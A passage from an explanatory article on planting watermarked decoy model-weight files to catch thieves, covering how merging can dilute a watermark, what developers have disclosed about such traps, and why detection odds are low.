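At α = 0.5, half of each parameter comes from the other model. EverTracer notes that a thief can gain the abilities of both models this way while erasing the mark. Simple merging requires two models with the same structure, so decoys made from public models are vulnerable. A thief who recognises the public original can merge the decoy with it and dilute exactly the changes that carry the mark.

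The owner can try all of these alterations before planting the file. *From Bits to Beliefs* varies the marked model's share of a merger from 90% down to 10%, and *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) removes up to half of a model's parameters and fine-tunes it on data including mathematics and French conversations. Because a decoy has no customers, the owner can train the mark in more heavily than in a commercial model and accept some loss of quality, as long as the decoy still seems worth stealing.

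### More proposals than known uses

Decoy weights have been proposed, but as of December 2026 no AI developer appears to have publicly described planting them, and there is no known case of one helping to catch a thief. NVIDIA's file was a prototype.

Anthropic has come closest to confirming the use of decoy weight files. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for "laying traps for potential attackers" to help protect model weights, and its May 2025 report lists honeypots among its monitoring measures. Neither document mentions fake weights. In February 2026 the company published ten notable controls for weight security, including limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access, but none was a decoy. The blog post on the August report lists the same kinds of control.

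This lack of public reports is weak evidence that nobody uses decoy weights, because a company has good reason to keep them secret. It also means that outsiders don't know how often such files raise false alarms or whether they fool intruders.

### When the thief leaves no mark to find

The watermark helps only if the thief takes the decoy, uses it in place of the real model, and lets other people reach it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the thief takes the decoy, a 20% chance that they then use it, and a 20% chance that the owner then finds the model and can query it. If the watermark survives 90% of the time, the owner has a 1.8% chance of ever getting a match. These figures are invented, but any of the steps could fail in practice. The access alert depends only on the thief taking the decoy and the alert working.

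A thief who takes both files can run them side by side, keep the better one and delete the other. A thief who chooses the decoy by mistake but keeps it private also leaves the owner nothing to test. In both cases the access alert may be the only evidence of the theft.

If the thief goes straight to the real file, the decoy produces no signal. The owner could watermark the real weights too, which would help if the thief released them. Until then, any evidence would have to come from the real file's access records and traffic leaving the network.
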